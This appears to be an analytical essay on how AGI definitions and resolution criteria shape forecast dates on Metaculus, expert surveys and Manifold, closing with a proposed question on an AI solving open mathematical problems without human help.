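1. The system passes a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who ask difficult questions in order to expose it.
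2. Given written instructions and suitable robotic hands, it assembles a detailed model car.
3. It answers exam questions in dozens of subjects, with at least 75% right in every subject and 90% on average.
4. It solves at least 90% of a set of programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and only its first answer to each one counts.

On 26 July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

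A few of these conditions limit human input, though none mentions independence. The SAT condition restricts training data. Applied literally, it might disqualify every large language model, since the training data of a model trained on much of the web probably includes more than ten SAT exams. The Atari condition limits practice, much as Chollet's measure of intelligence does. The programming condition forbids anyone from picking the best of several attempts. The model car condition limits human input less, because the robot has to build the car without help but can follow instructions that a person wrote.

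None of the conditions requires a new idea. A judge in the harder Turing test could ask for an invention, but the system only has to respond as convincingly as a person would, and most people would struggle to invent something too. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model that can't create truly novel capabilities for itself might still satisfy the criteria. Traders gave a 76% chance that the harder question would turn out to be too weak, but there were very few of them and they bet play money.

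Between 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved nine months later, from November 2027 into 2028, even though models improved enormously. The median for the harder question moved about eight months earlier over the same period. Forecasters may have started to doubt that anybody would hold the right kind of Turing test, or wondered how strictly Metaculus would apply the limit on SAT exams. If so, the 2028 date partly reflects expectations about how the question will be tested and judged, rather than about what AI will be able to do.

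Metaculus has a separate question for one of the requirements, the Turing test. In a 2025 version of Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), the estimate was May 2029, about four years before the 2025 estimate for the first general AI system. The model car requirement may account for much of the difference, in which case the gap would largely reflect expectations about robotics. However, only 175 people had forecast the Turing test, against about 1,800 for the general AI question, so the two groups may just have had different views.

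### Professionals, programmers and the wider economy

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a much stricter definition, under which AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that outperformed nine out of ten lawyers, accountants and programmers would still not qualify if its novels were worse than a 90th-percentile novelist's. The definition therefore requires creative ability, but of a more ordinary kind than an Einstein Test does. It doesn't explicitly require independence, though it's hard to see how a system could outperform a good lawyer if another lawyer had to keep correcting it.

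The institute's experts gave a median 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, their median year was 2050, while superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave 2047. People quoting these dates can easily leave out the assumption. A typical expert who gives AGI an 80% chance this century, and half of that by 2050, gives it only about a 40% chance by 2050, and so would not consider it more likely than not until a later year.

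At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called the "automated coder", an AI that could replace all the programmers at a company trying to build AGI. It would need a good deal of autonomy, but people could still choose the research goals and judge the results. The group treats it as a step towards more general systems, so the date it forecasts for this milestone is not a date for AGI.

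Companies may already be fairly close to this milestone. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude had written more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, and that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. But neither figure shows that the companies could do without their programmers. They may be the only ones who can write the remaining code, and someone still has to decide whether the AI-written code is what the company needs.

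The milestone also shows that intuitions about which jobs machines will take over last can be unreliable. In the 2023 survey, researchers most often named "Computer and Mathematical" work as among the last that machines could take over.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, suggests separating three events that people call the arrival of AGI. First, the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, businesses and the public start to use it widely. Later still, it has a measurable effect on jobs, productivity or national security. After factories began to adopt electric power, for example, productivity gains took two to four decades to spread through American manufacturing. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no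 major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

This is a useful distinction, but Sarma and colleagues misapply it to AI Impacts' survey. They say full automation of labour requires economic deployment, even though the survey's definition explicitly excludes adoption. They also take their definition of high-level machine intelligence from a different survey. That definition is much easier to meet, because machines only have to do *most* professions as well as a *typical* person. Language models wrote most of the review's text, and the human authors checked and revised it, so it isn't clear where these mistakes came from. They matter because they make a puzzling result look reasonable. A gap of 69 years would be much less surprising if one group of researchers had forecast what machines could do and the other had forecast what employers would do with them.

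Sarma and colleagues also argue that resolution criteria narrow the target, and that this probably makes the forecast dates on sites like Metaculus earlier than those in surveys. That seems generally right, since a list of tests is usually easier to satisfy than "every task". But a list can also make the date later if it includes a test that nobody bothers to run, or a rule that capable systems break for irrelevant reasons.

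Forecasts also differ for reasons other than the definition. The institute's definition leaves out physical work, so it should be easier to meet than "every task", yet its experts gave a later date than AI Impacts' respondents. The two surveys reached different people at different times, and the institute's date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Manifold's traders, using Metaculus's criteria, at one point had an expected date of 2036. Part of the difference from Metaculus's date may arise because an expected date is an average, which a few very late guesses can raise, while a median hardly moves. Sarma and colleagues find that people in the same organisation, with the same data and definition, often reach very different conclusions.

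### Why the dates can't be averaged

| Milestone | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | One system passes four tests that a typical graduate could pass | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | One system passes four harder tests, including building a model car | October 2032 |
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
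| The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | AI outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens by 2100 |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

The average of these dates, using 2050 for the fourth, is 2050. This average doesn't forecast any event, because the dates are for different milestones. Adding another easy milestone to the table would make the average earlier even if nobody's beliefs about AI had changed.

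Averaging makes more sense when two wordings describe the same event, as AI Impacts' two milestones arguably do. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examines the choices involved in turning such answers into a single forecast. Combining the 2023 forecasts for both milestones gives 2073. But if respondents had different events in mind, as the gap between the two dates suggests, 2073 may not represent their beliefs about either event. Reporting both dates with their definitions avoids this problem and takes only one more line.

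The choice of definition also affects what people recommend doing about AI. Sarma and colleagues describe policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### Solving a problem or helping to solve it

Whether a forecast comes true can depend on a few words about human help. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% and another quarter at 30%. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about a similar task without mentioning assistance, and respondents thought it would take 27 years, until about 2050.

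OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. If mathematicians accept it, the panel's event happened about 14 years before the 2040 deadline. It doesn't matter whether the agents found the method themselves or somebody named it in the prompt, because either would count as substantial assistance. If the panel had forecast that AI would solve the problem *independently*, the result would depend on the prompt, which OpenAI hasn't published.

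### Writing a question about independence and creation

No forecasting site appears to have a question based directly on machines that reason and create independently of human input. Writing one forces several decisions that the description leaves open. Here is one possible version:

*By 31 December 2028, will a single AI system solve at least 5 of 50 open mathematical problems under these rules?*

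| Part of the question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Field | Number theory and combinatorics. After the developer hands over a finished system, five mathematicians choose 50 open problems whose solutions they would consider worth publishing, and write them in Lean. |
| Permitted inputs | Human training data and design, a general-purpose harness, papers published before the handover, and the bare statement of each problem. Once a run starts, nobody may send a message, suggest a method or choose among results. |
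| Record of attempts | One run per problem, with a budget of $1,000. The testers publish logs of all 50 runs, and any run that somebody restarts counts as a failure. |
| Novelty check | Two specialists spend three months looking for earlier solutions. A proof doesn't count if they find one published before the handover. |
| Judges | Lean checks the proofs. Three mathematicians with no financial ties to AI developers settle any other dispute by majority vote and publish their reasons. |
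| Deadline | The runs end by 31 December 2028, and the judges rule by 30 June 2029. If nobody runs the test, the question is void. |

Mathematics is the obvious field because a program can check whether the reasoning holds. Choosing the problems after the handover keeps the developer from training the system on them. It also settles whether a solution would be valuable before a famous company is waiting for the judges' verdict. The novelty check addresses both recall and creation, though it could miss an unpublished proof in somebody's drafts. Mestre raised the same worry about Claude's enzyme discovery.

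The rule about an unused test matters because a "no" in that case would mix a forecast about machines with one about whether anyone would pay for the test. The cost would be modest, at most $50,000 for computing, plus the mathematicians' time.

If a system takes the test and proves three of the 50 statements, the question resolves "no". Now suppose the system, problems and judges stay the same, but the rule on guidance changes to let a mathematician make one suggestion per problem after reading the system's failed attempt. The suggestion might be as short as "try induction on the number of edges". If that help lets the system prove four more statements, for a total of seven, the question resolves "yes".

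The effect on the forecast date depends on how fast systems improve. If the number of problems they can solve alone doubles each year, they will go from solving three to solving five in about nine months, so allowing the suggestion would bring the date forward by about that much. Banning human training data would change the date far more, because no current language model would be eligible, and a forecaster might reasonably predict that no system will qualify this century.

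The number of attempts allowed can also change a forecast's result, even if the amount of human input stays the same. GPT-6 Astra solved two of Epoch AI's 68 Erdős problems with one fixed-budget attempt at each, and reportedly five across all attempts. If the threshold were three solved problems, the result would be "no" when counting only the single attempts and "yes" when counting all of them.

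### A clean answer or the right question

This question would be fairly easy to resolve, but a "yes" would not establish that a machine is AGI, because a specialised theorem prover that couldn't write a letter might pass. The threshold of five is also arbitrary, since a machine that solved one profound problem and none of the other 49 might have created more than a machine that solved five minor ones.

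The test would be more general, and closer to the description of AGI, if it also included new drug candidates, legal arguments and short stories, and required success in most of them. But each added field would give the judges more to disagree about. No program can check whether a story is good, and it might take years to find out whether a drug works. The judges would also need a separate rule for what counts as new, because an earlier proof is much easier to find in the literature than an earlier plot.

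Someone who cares most about the concept could ask directly whether most of a panel of experts will agree by 2035 that a machine reasons and creates independently of human input. This question covers every field and avoids arbitrary thresholds. But panel members might interpret "independently" differently, and forecasters would have to predict the panel's opinions as well as the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute reduces this problem by giving its panel a detailed definition, though the members still have to judge whether a machine is better than the top tenth of novelists.

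Neither version seems best for every purpose. A funder deciding whether to pay for more tests needs a result that nobody can dispute, while someone planning for AGI needs to know how relevant that result is to AGI. Manifold's question about whether Metaculus's criteria are too weak suggests a way to serve both, which is to forecast the test result and its relevance separately. A forecaster might give a 40% chance that some system will pass the mathematics test by the deadline, and a 25% chance that a system that passes will also reason and create independently in most other fields. That makes a 10% chance of both. Another forecaster could agree about the 40% but put the second figure at 75%, which makes 30%. They can then see that they disagree only about how far success in mathematics would carry over to other fields.
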